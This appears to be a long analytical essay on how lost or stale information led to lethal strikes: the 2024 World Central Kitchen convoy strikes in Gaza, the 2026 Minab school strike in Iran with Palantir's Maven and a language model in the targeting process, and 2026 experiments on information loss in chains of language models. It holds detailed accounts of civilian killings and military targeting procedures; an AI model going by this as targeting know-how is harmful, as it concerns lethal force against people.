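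WCK's movement plan would have identified the vehicles. It listed the task, the vehicles, the route, and the people, with their photographs. The charity had sent it to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), the Israeli office that coordinates aid in Gaza. The CLA translated the approved details and passed them to Southern Command, the headquarters above the forces in Gaza. Many Israelis knew about the delivery, and a senior commander was at the jetty that day.

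The details of the plan were lost within Southern Command. The command's main order dealt mostly with the jetty, while the movements of the trucks and escort vehicles were in an annex that staff distributed separately some hours later. The military's investigators found that the higher levels of the command had not passed the details down to the brigade and the drone operator. Binskin was less certain, and wrote of a failure to distribute "and/or" read the documents. If staff received the annex but did not read it, a better distribution list would not fix the problem.

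The drone's video did not make up for the missing plan. WCK had put its logo on the roofs of its vehicles, but the investigators found that the drone operators could not see the stickers at night. World Central Kitchen (2026) disputes this and says the IDF had "full visual clarity" of clearly marked vehicles. Binskin confirmed that the original video was sharper than the grainy clip the IDF had shown to foreign officials, but he did not question the finding about the logos. A sharp video can still fail to show a sticker if there is too little light, or if the camera detects heat and the sticker is as warm as the roof.

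### From one gunman to three vehicles

The brigade became suspicious when a locally hired guard on top of the third truck fired into the air as the trucks left a WCK reception centre. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, thought this looked like Hamas hijacking the aid. At the warehouse, the drone showed 15 to 20 people around the escort vehicles, including two to four gunmen. The major and the brigade's chief of staff, Colonel Nochi Mendel, classified the gunmen as Hamas.

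WCK did not allow its security staff to carry weapons, and the CLA said it would have refused a request for armed guards. Binskin could not establish how armed men came to be on the convoy. He also could not rule out that WCK had unknowingly hired guards from a group with links to Hamas, though WCK says allegations that it was itself linked to Hamas are false. The brigade therefore had reason to suspect the guards, but it extended this suspicion to everyone who left the warehouse.

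| What the drone showed | What the brigade concluded | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A guard fires from a truck | Hamas has seized the convoy | The movement plan |
| Gunmen stand among the escort vehicles | The people with them are Hamas too | The names and photographs of WCK's staff |
| A driver puts an object into a vehicle | The object is a gun | A second look, which showed a bag |
| Survivors run to the next vehicle | That vehicle is a target too | A new identification |

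The brigade also had evidence against its conclusion. The known gunmen left in the guards' vehicle, which drove north while the WCK vehicles went west. A drone followed it for about three minutes and showed up to four armed men getting out at another warehouse. The brigade decided not to attack them because they would be inside too soon. At most four gunmen had been seen near the WCK vehicles, which suggested that all of them had gone north. Binskin does not give a time for the sighting, but it probably came before the first strike on the WCK vehicles. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), published four days after the strikes, states that a commander "mistakenly assumed" that the gunmen were in the accompanying vehicles.

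The IDF hit the three vehicles between 23:09 and 23:13, about two minutes apart. One person probably died in the first vehicle, and two survivors ran to the second. After the second strike, two people reached the third vehicle, where all four occupants died. The brigade's attack cell did not re-identify its target before the second or third strike, which the IDF considered a breach of its procedures and rules of engagement.

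The brigade's confidence should have been falling by then. The death toll implies that three people were in the first vehicle. If the brigade put the chance that one of them was armed at 60%, the chance that one of the two survivors was the gunman would be 40%. If a drone would notice a weapon on a running man half the time, that chance would fall to 25% once the operator had seen no weapon on either survivor. The people already in the second and third vehicles had done nothing except leave the warehouse in the same group.

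A *Guardian* investigation in September 2026 found that the Israeli army had a name for this reasoning. Arab News' *Aid workers in Gaza killed by Israel due to guilt by association* reports the term as *haflala*, or "incrimination", the practice of treating people as targets because of whom they are with. Mendel told investigators that the aid workers had "mixed together" with armed men, and that this "certainly" made the whole convoy a target. The officers interviewed by the *Guardian* disagreed about the rule. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general, thought that anyone who escaped from an incriminated vehicle could incriminate the next one. An officer from the initial investigation said that one armed man could not incriminate 20 people, and that the later strikes were against orders because nobody knew whom they were hitting.

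### An approval that nobody asked for

The convoy was in a zone where any strike needed the approval of the division commander, Brigadier General Itzik Cohen. While the vehicles stood at the warehouse, the brigade asked for permission to attack them. Its superiors refused because the aid trucks were too close, and the division commander prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The brigade commander passed this order to Mendel.

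When the vehicles drove away, the brigade's staff decided that the situation had changed and they could now attack. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that Mendel gave the order without going back to Cohen. Cohen, whose approval the rules required, therefore did not approve the attack. As at Kunduz, missing information explains why officers believed they had found the enemy, but not why they skipped the authorisation.

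The drone crew had told Mendel that an armed man was in one of the vehicles. *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes* (Abushamala, 2026) summarises an interview with Australia's ABC in which he said that the operators at Palmachim air base had confirmed this before he authorised the strike. He could have asked them how sure they were that the object was a gun, or where the other armed men had gone. He could also have called Cohen while the drone crew kept watching.

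The brigade's attack cell had already told the CLA, the one office that knew the plan, about armed men on the convoy. The CLA could not reach WCK's team directly, so it contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which eventually got a WhatsApp message to a worker at the warehouse. He replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges appear to have continued after the strikes. What the CLA told the brigade about the white vehicles is not public, and Israel has refused to give the family of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian victim, recordings of the conversations between the drone operators and their commanders. On the known facts, the brigade asked about the guns and not about the vehicles, although the CLA might have been able to answer a question about the vehicles from its own files.

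### Later accounts

The IDF dismissed Mendel and the major from their posts in April 2024 and reprimanded three more senior officers. On 19 August 2026 it announced in *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents Examined by the General Staff* (2026) that it would not open a criminal investigation. Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision "shameful", according to The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026).

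According to the new account, officers took the vehicles for Hamas partly because the convoy had left its agreed route. But the head of the military's inquiry had told Binskin that investigators discovered the change of route only later, and that it played no part that night. Binskin also found that the brigade had decided to attack before the vehicles turned south. His version is more plausible, because the brigade had never received the route and so could hardly have noticed a departure from it.

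The IDF also said that its personnel tried for about half an hour, without success, to reach WCK and verify that the people in the vehicles did not belong to the charity. According to Binskin, the CLA did reach WCK, though slowly, and its question was about guns.

The dismissed major, who guided the strikes, has a different job title in each of the two Israeli statements. In the 2024 statement he is the brigade's fire support commander, but in the English text of the 2026 statement he is its "Humanitarian Assistance Officer", which makes him sound responsible for aid. This is probably a translation error, because the Hebrew word *siyua* can mean either kind of support.

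Mendel's leaked testimony suggests why nobody corrected the brigade's assumptions earlier. He said that superiors had praised his unit for previous strikes on people thought to be seizing aid, and that the only difference this time was that foreigners died. If some of those earlier identifications were also wrong, the unit would have learned from the praise to repeat them. Another officer's guess that 90% of qualified people would have acted as Mendel's team did is some evidence against blaming the strikes on one unusual officer. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post that its policy does not allow attacks on a humanitarian convoy merely because a member is armed, and that Mendel had wrongly believed everyone in the vehicles was Hamas.

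Troops also lacked information about aid workers in two other cases that the IDF decided in August 2026. In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint held up an MSF convoy because they did not know it had received final approval to move. The convoy turned back without permission, and two of its passengers died, possibly from ricocheting warning shots. In February 2024, troops in Khan Yunis shelled a building without current information that it belonged to MSF, whose sign was on the side they could not see. Two people died. Both incidents came before the WCK strikes, so failures to pass information from aid coordinators to troops had already contributed to deaths.

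After April 2024 the IDF changed its rules for approving strikes and set up a joint cell where the CLA, Southern Command and aid groups coordinate. Binskin wanted further measures, including reliable live communication with aid workers, vehicle markings visible at night, and satellite positions for the vehicles. The markings look the most robust, because they would appear in the video the drone crew is already watching. A satellite position sent to the CLA would still have to be passed down to the brigade, as the movement plan should have been.

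On 21 November 2026 an Israeli strike in Gaza City killed three Palestinians in a vehicle carrying food for World Central Kitchen, according to Khaleej Times' *Israeli strike kills three in vehicle distributing aid in Gaza, witnesses say* (2026). The military said it had targeted several militants in the area, but did not immediately explain why it had hit a vehicle that appeared to be distributing aid.

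## The school in Minab in 2026: a correct note outside the targeting database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people. An American intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the analyst's note stayed for more than six years in a tool with no link to the database that the US military uses to develop targets. When staff drew up the target list for the first day of the war, the database record still described the school as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

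The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and nearly everything known about the chain of command comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry but said they could share only some of what they knew.

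### A school with its own entrance

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. A barrier and a separate entrance were built in 2016, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Commercial satellite images suggest that the work was finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

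These images gave strong clues about what the building was for. The Slovenian news report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* points out that the school also had a website and an entry on Google Maps. Anyone who searched for the place could have learned that it was a school.

It is less clear what remained next door. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, cite archived pages from the school's website that place it beside an IRGC-operated compound. doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that Minab's mayor claimed the compound had closed about 15 years earlier and all military personnel had left. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the American record was out of date about the whole compound, and correcting only the school's entry would have left another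 mistaken target on the list.

### The note and the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting on the inquiry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and the analyst in 2019 used a tool outside it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

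The wording of the note is not public. The Decoder's headline says it identified a school, but the article, like Bloomberg's account, says only that the analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), describes a concern about whether the military classification was accurate. A note that the building was now a school should have taken it off any target list, whereas a note about a new wall and entrance would only have given someone a reason to look again.

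The headline of a Russian translation, InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), goes further and says that the Pentagon was warned before the strike. That is true only in the sense that a US government employee had written a note. No published account shows that the note reached anyone who chose or approved targets.

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder, and the Senate letter says the building "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. Nobody has said publicly when these reviews took place or what the reviewers looked at. A reviewer can order new images or read the existing record and confirm it. Confirming the record adds no information about the site, but it puts a recent date on an old observation, so the next reader has more confidence in it. This may be why, as The New Indian Express reports, confidence in the classification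 stayed high at every stage.

The published account of the imagery is not quite consistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But the wall, the separate entrance and the pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the school without anyone recognising it, in which case newer images might not have helped. The Pentagon could resolve this by publishing the date of the images.

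Old records were a known problem. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the military's early AI work, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws in MIDB, the DIA did not directly address them and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

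### Approving a thousand targets

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations had collapsed shortly before, so staff had only days to assess and approve all the targets.

Newspapers differ on how the site got onto the list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that staff added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, though it was unclear whether the school was one of them. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that the compound probably came from a list that CENTCOM had maintained for decades. Both accounts could be right, because staff can add an old database entry to a strike list late.

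Albergotti's sources said that people normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and refer anything odd to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. They did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison at Minab. The software is good at spotting changes, but it runs only after a person has noticed something odd, and a reviewer with an old image would not see recent changes.

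The tight timetable does not fully explain why nobody looked the school up. Searching public maps and websites for 1,000 sites, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours. Twenty people could do that in little more than one working day if they were assigned to it.

The Pentagon had previously employed people to do similar work. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, it built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, writes that under the 2022 strategy, staff were to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Hegseth cut about 90% of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, who would have needed about 21 working days for the search described above. Turse (2026),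 in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials from the inquiry blamed a staff shortage and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Bloomberg leaves open whether one would have raised questions about the school. It might well have, because people who map the civilian surroundings of a target look for buildings such as schools, and this one was on Google Maps. Officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year, but they were speaking of all operations, not this one in particular.

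It is also uncertain whether anyone carried out target vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a record. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but that review could have been validation, which takes the record's description as given. Vetting was the formal step most likely to uncover the 2019 note, because it sends the question back to the agencies that hold such notes. But an agency that consulted only MIDB would have confirmed the error.

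The published accounts do not name the officer who approved this target. The officer apparently received a record that classified the site as an IRGC facility, with no sign of doubt. The officer could have asked for vetting, the date of the latest image or a review by the civilian-harm team. Nobody can personally do this for 1,000 targets, so a commander needs to know which records are weak, and the note would have shown that this one was.

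### The strike and the death toll

The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that US Navy ships launch from far away at coordinates chosen beforehand. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the New York Times report of the preliminary findings, according to which CENTCOM officers created those coordinates from outdated DIA data. With a missile of this kind, there was no crew above Minab to notice a playground, whereas the helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing.

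Just Security puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. It counts three impacts, whereas Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the building and its grounds. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and telephoned their parents, and the second impact hit that room. A munitions specialist who studied images for Reuters thought that the school and the neighbouring compound were attacked simultaneously or nearly so. The principal's actions would have taken some minutes, so one of these accounts is probably wrong about the timing.

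Estimates of the death toll vary and have been hard for outsiders to check. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that the agency could not reach the site and that foreign journalists need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities. In the first week, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV gives 168 civilians in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). ARY News reports 182 dead, made up of 168 students and 14 teachers, perhaps because someone mistook the total of 168 for the number of students. Newswav's headline gives 175, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives more than 170, mostly students.

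Bloomberg reports lower figures of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The monitoring group Airwars spent months compiling the names and ages of the dead from public sources. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says the attack killed more than 100 schoolchildren. A list of names is the best evidence for a minimum death toll because others can check each name, but it will undercount the dead if some left no public trace.

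### What Maven does

The proposed targets passed through the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, in one program where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets, help to rank them and recommend how to hit them, including the munitions and fuel required.

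According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven is used between the first intelligence inputs and the later human reviews. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and comparing it with an operation's aims, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this in several minutes. RUSI quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, as saying that AI tools had turned hours or even days of work "into seconds". Cooper has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

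The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials' account does not make clear whether the software picked the site from a larger pool or people used the software to assemble a list that already contained it. Maven did not create the error in either case. But if the software ranked the targets, the wrong classification, which made the school eligible as a target, may also have raised its rank by placing it in the IRGC's naval division, a high priority for CENTCOM.

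Maven also includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti says it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A model that summarises files adds a step at which a caveat can be lost, whereas a model that proposes targets influences which files people open at all.

No published evidence shows that Claude handled the Minab file. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that Claude powers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. If Claude did summarise the record, it would have needed access to another source, such as the 2019 note or the school's website, to detect the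 mistake.

### People, software or both

The public evidence for the main claims differs a good deal in strength.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A wall and a separate entrance divided the school from the compound by 2017 | Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can inspect |
| CENTCOM used AI tools to speed up the campaign | Cooper's public statements |
| An American Tomahawk hit the school | Images of missile fragments, a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring compound, and unnamed officials |
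| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in an unlinked tool | Unnamed officials |
| The site went through Maven as a proposed target | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| CENTCOM asked for target vetting | Nothing published either way |

Albergotti's article in Semafor on 18 March put the blame on people. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with aspects of the campaign, said that analysts missed subtle changes in satellite images and either overlooked the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in far more information and even an internet search could have prevented the strike.

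The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September report listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. They said some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It was not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting weak intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

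The two explanations conflict less than the headlines suggest. Semafor's sources explained how the record came to be wrong, and Bloomberg's explained why nobody corrected it in February 2026. An analyst leaving the record unchanged in 2019 and an officer trusting Maven too much seven years later could both have happened. Bloomberg's sources are much better placed to say what staff expected from Maven, because they had worked on the inquiry. Semafor's spoke less than three weeks after the strike and mostly described how targeting normally works. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous too, and officials whose colleagues face blame have a reason to point to software or to Hegseth's cuts. Palantir also has a commercial interest in defending Maven, because it sells the product.

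AI was already part of the process and did not prevent the strike, so Albergotti's argument that AI would have avoided the mistake also needs qualifying. A program can compare a target with Google Maps only if someone has built that check and staff use it.

Palantir may be right in the narrow sense that software has not malfunctioned if it accurately displays a wrong record. The design could still have misled users, for example by showing the classification without the date of the observation it was based on. The public does not know what reviewers saw on their screens. The Pentagon and Palantir could settle most of the dispute by releasing a few redacted documents.

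| Evidence | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Maven's logs for the Minab site | Did the software propose or rank it, and did anyone open the underlying record? |
| Screenshots from the version in use that month | Could a reviewer see how old the classification was? |
| Contracts, manuals and training material | Had anyone told staff that Maven would catch stale data? |
| The history of the MIDB entry | Who revalidated the site, when, and from which images? |
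| The 2019 note and a list of its readers | Did it mention a school, and did anyone act on it? |
| Requests for vetting, and the replies | Did CENTCOM ask the agencies to check? |

The training material matters most for the charge of overreliance. If staff were taught that Maven checked for outdated intelligence, they were following their instructions, and the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the material. The charge is much stronger if they were taught to check the intelligence themselves. Engineers could also run the original target list through the February version of Maven to see whether it had enough information to flag the school.

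### Maven's earlier record

Maven's history is of limited use in this dispute. The name originally belonged to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to train software to recognise objects in drone video. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays accuracy figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10%. These models are years old, so the figures are weak evidence about the present system. They also measure only object detection, and a program that correctly marks every building in an image could still have an out-of-date label for one of them.

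In 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody knew who was in it.

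In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for an effect of Maven's software on civilians in Somalia. The software arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. The figures are in Bot Mutiny.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
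| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 people. Maven could still have caused the increase in strikes, because the programme was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first period had so few strikes that a gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if nothing had changed.

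The larger difficulty is that other things changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without any software. Since the looser rules came in before December 2017, the "before" period already includes some of their effect.

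A better study would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was not introduced, or compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Outsiders cannot make the second comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role. His study does not show that Maven caused the deaths. But he found no evidence that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, which weakens confident claims that it did.

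The military may not always know what role AI played in a strike either. According to Airwars, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets for strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that those strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and that CENTCOM later said it "did not know" about the part AI had played. If the command kept no better records in 2026, some of the evidence needed to judge Maven's role at Minab may not exist.

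### New checks and an unpublished report

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or anything that should disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors they find, how many they miss or how often they raise false alarms.

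Suppose, to illustrate what such a check could change, that 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong. Careful reviewers catch half of them, so 5 get through. Reviewers who believe that the software has already checked the records look less closely and catch 2, so 8 get through. Bloomberg's sources describe people relying in this way on a check that did not exist. If the software did catch 8 of the 10, even the less careful reviewers would let through only 1 or 2. The improvement would be smaller if the software and the reviewers tended to miss the same records, for instance because both depended on the same old image.

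If the software also flags 5% of the correct records, staff will have to examine about 58 sites to find 8 real errors. A team of ten could manage that, but CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had one person at the time of the strike.

Some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps. This would probably have caught the error in Minab, but it would help less with a building that is missing from public maps. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has announced a similar programme using AI agents. The published accounts mention no new link between MIDB and the tool that held the analyst's note, and no faster timetable for MARS. Without these, an analyst who notices a change could still record it where the people choosing targets will not see it.

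The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Reuters reported within a week that American investigators thought US forces were probably to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* recounts that the New York Times reported on 11 March that the preliminary inquiry had reached this conclusion. ARY News misreported this as the Pentagon accepting responsibility. On 14 July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

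Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release its findings. That month CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In their letter, senators asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August how analysts report doubts about a target and what happens when they do.

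Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been all but complete for months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, carried by The Straits Times, said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report does not appear to have come out since. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. In October the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days may not begin while it continues to do so.

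## Experiments on language models that pass information along a chain

A language model that summarises intelligence files for a targeting staff, as Claude reportedly does inside Maven, is one more relay between the sensor and the authoriser. Human relays also lose a good deal of information, as the cases from Vincennes to Minab show, so the practical question is whether a model loses less. The experiments on models described here all date from 2026. The relay experiments used invented work briefs, arithmetic problems, puzzle games, product orders and political questions, not real targeting data.

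### Copying twelve facts

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave chains of language models short work briefs, each built from twelve facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained and which step had to come first. The first model read the original brief and wrote it out again. Each later model saw only the previous model's message. After each of six handovers, a separate model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

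Zeng tried five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and number exactly, a JSON form with six fixed headings, lists of three-part statements, and lines that each pair a label with a value. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handovers in every format, and all of them survived in prose with the instruction to be exact. Most of the small loss came at the first handover, when the model converted the brief into the new format. Also asking each model to work out which item was most urgent made no measurable difference to what survived.

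A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. Precise prose did best, with 96% after the first handover and 82% after the sixth. JSON started at only 80% but lost less than 5 percentage points after that, perhaps because its fixed headings gave each fact a stable place. After the first handover, even this model kept roughly 94% to 99% of the remaining facts each time, compared with the 80% assumed in the opening example of an invented chain of command.

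Zeng also introduced an error halfway along the small model's chains, replacing the name of the person responsible for a task with another plausible name. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived about as often in unaltered copies of the same chains. The error did not measurably reduce the survival of the other eleven facts, although in free prose the test could not rule out a loss of up to 13 points. No relay could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief implied the right one. Zeng did not repeat this test with the strong model, but a model that copies more accurately would presumably preserve a wrong name at least as well, just as a perfect relay given the Minab record would have passed on "naval facility" unchanged.

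The experiment's main limit is that Zeng told every model to reproduce the complete message, whereas targeting software summarises, ranks and recommends. An armed force has little reason to pass a message through a language model unless it wants the message changed, because an ordinary computer can forward an exact copy. Zeng accepts this limit and suggests that the steep losses in other studies come from chains whose stages change the content.

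### Chains that change the message

The steepest loss that Zeng cites comes from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). Zeng reports that accuracy in the paper's delegation experiment fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. This is equivalent to losing about 24% of the remaining correct answers at each stage if the 90.7% was measured before the first stage, or about 29% if it was measured after.

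The theory in the same work extends the data processing inequality from messages to decisions. If no new evidence enters the chain, a chain of models cannot on average decide better than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything the chain started with. Real models are not ideal, so a chain can still decide better than a single model because it has more steps in which to reason.

Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, found that passing work along a chain can either lower or raise a model's accuracy. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 arithmetic questions, and it got 75.0% right when it answered directly. When it was split into five roles that passed JSON messages to one another, it got 45.0%. The same five roles got 82.0% with plain text messages, so the message format alone made a difference of 37 points. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) held the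 stages and the computing budget fixed, varied one interface between stages, and found a similar loss of up to 40 points.

An early error can also greatly reduce the accuracy of such chains. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), researchers introduced one fault at the first stage of a chain in which each later stage saw only its predecessor's output. Three of the four models kept only 23% to 37% of their fault-free accuracy, and the fourth kept 67%. Recovery depended on whether a later stage could work out the missing content. For example, a later stage can redo a sum if the numbers are still in the message, but it cannot work out from the word "depot" that a building is a bakery.

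Ao and colleagues also show why a good summary can leave out the wrong thing. In their example, a specialist inspects ten resources and learns which of 1,024 possible places holds a single backup, but can send only ten yes-or-no answers. Later someone asks for one of the ten resources or, less often, for the backup. The report that answers the most requests without a further check uses all ten answers on the resources, and finding the backup may then take 1,023 checks. If the ten answers give the backup's location instead, no request needs more than one check. A brief that suits the commander's usual questions may likewise omit a rare fact that is very hard to find again, such as a change in what a building is used for.

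In later experiments, Ao and colleagues tested whether adding a reviewer improves decisions. A language model planned eight service assignments from short reports and got five right. A second model reviewed the plans using the same reports, and the score stayed at five. A reviewer that could request the complete records got all eight right, after reading a little over two extra records per case. Eight cases are very few, but the researchers also calculated that the first planner had already made the best possible use of the reports, so a reviewer needed more information to improve on its plans.

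### Conclusions that take several observations

Zeng's facts were explicit in the brief, but the most important fact about a target is often one that someone has to infer, such as what a building is used for. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this kind of knowledge with agents, which are language models that take actions as well as answer questions. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game with two dials, two buttons and four lamps, the player had to discover that two of the lamps showed the correct dial settings.

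Each life lasted until the agent won, ran out of moves or triggered a rule that ended the game. Without help, one model reached the goal in 0.6% of its lives. When it had a note of at most 300 characters containing the rules, it did so in 95.8%, so a short note could hold the rules and the model could act on them.

Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and passed notes to the next. All six models tested learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history did not pass through the notes.

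| What the next agent received | What the writer of the note could read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The complete record of earlier lives | No note | As good as the single agent |
| A 300-character note | The complete record | Recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest |
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | After eight lives, level with the single agent after about four |

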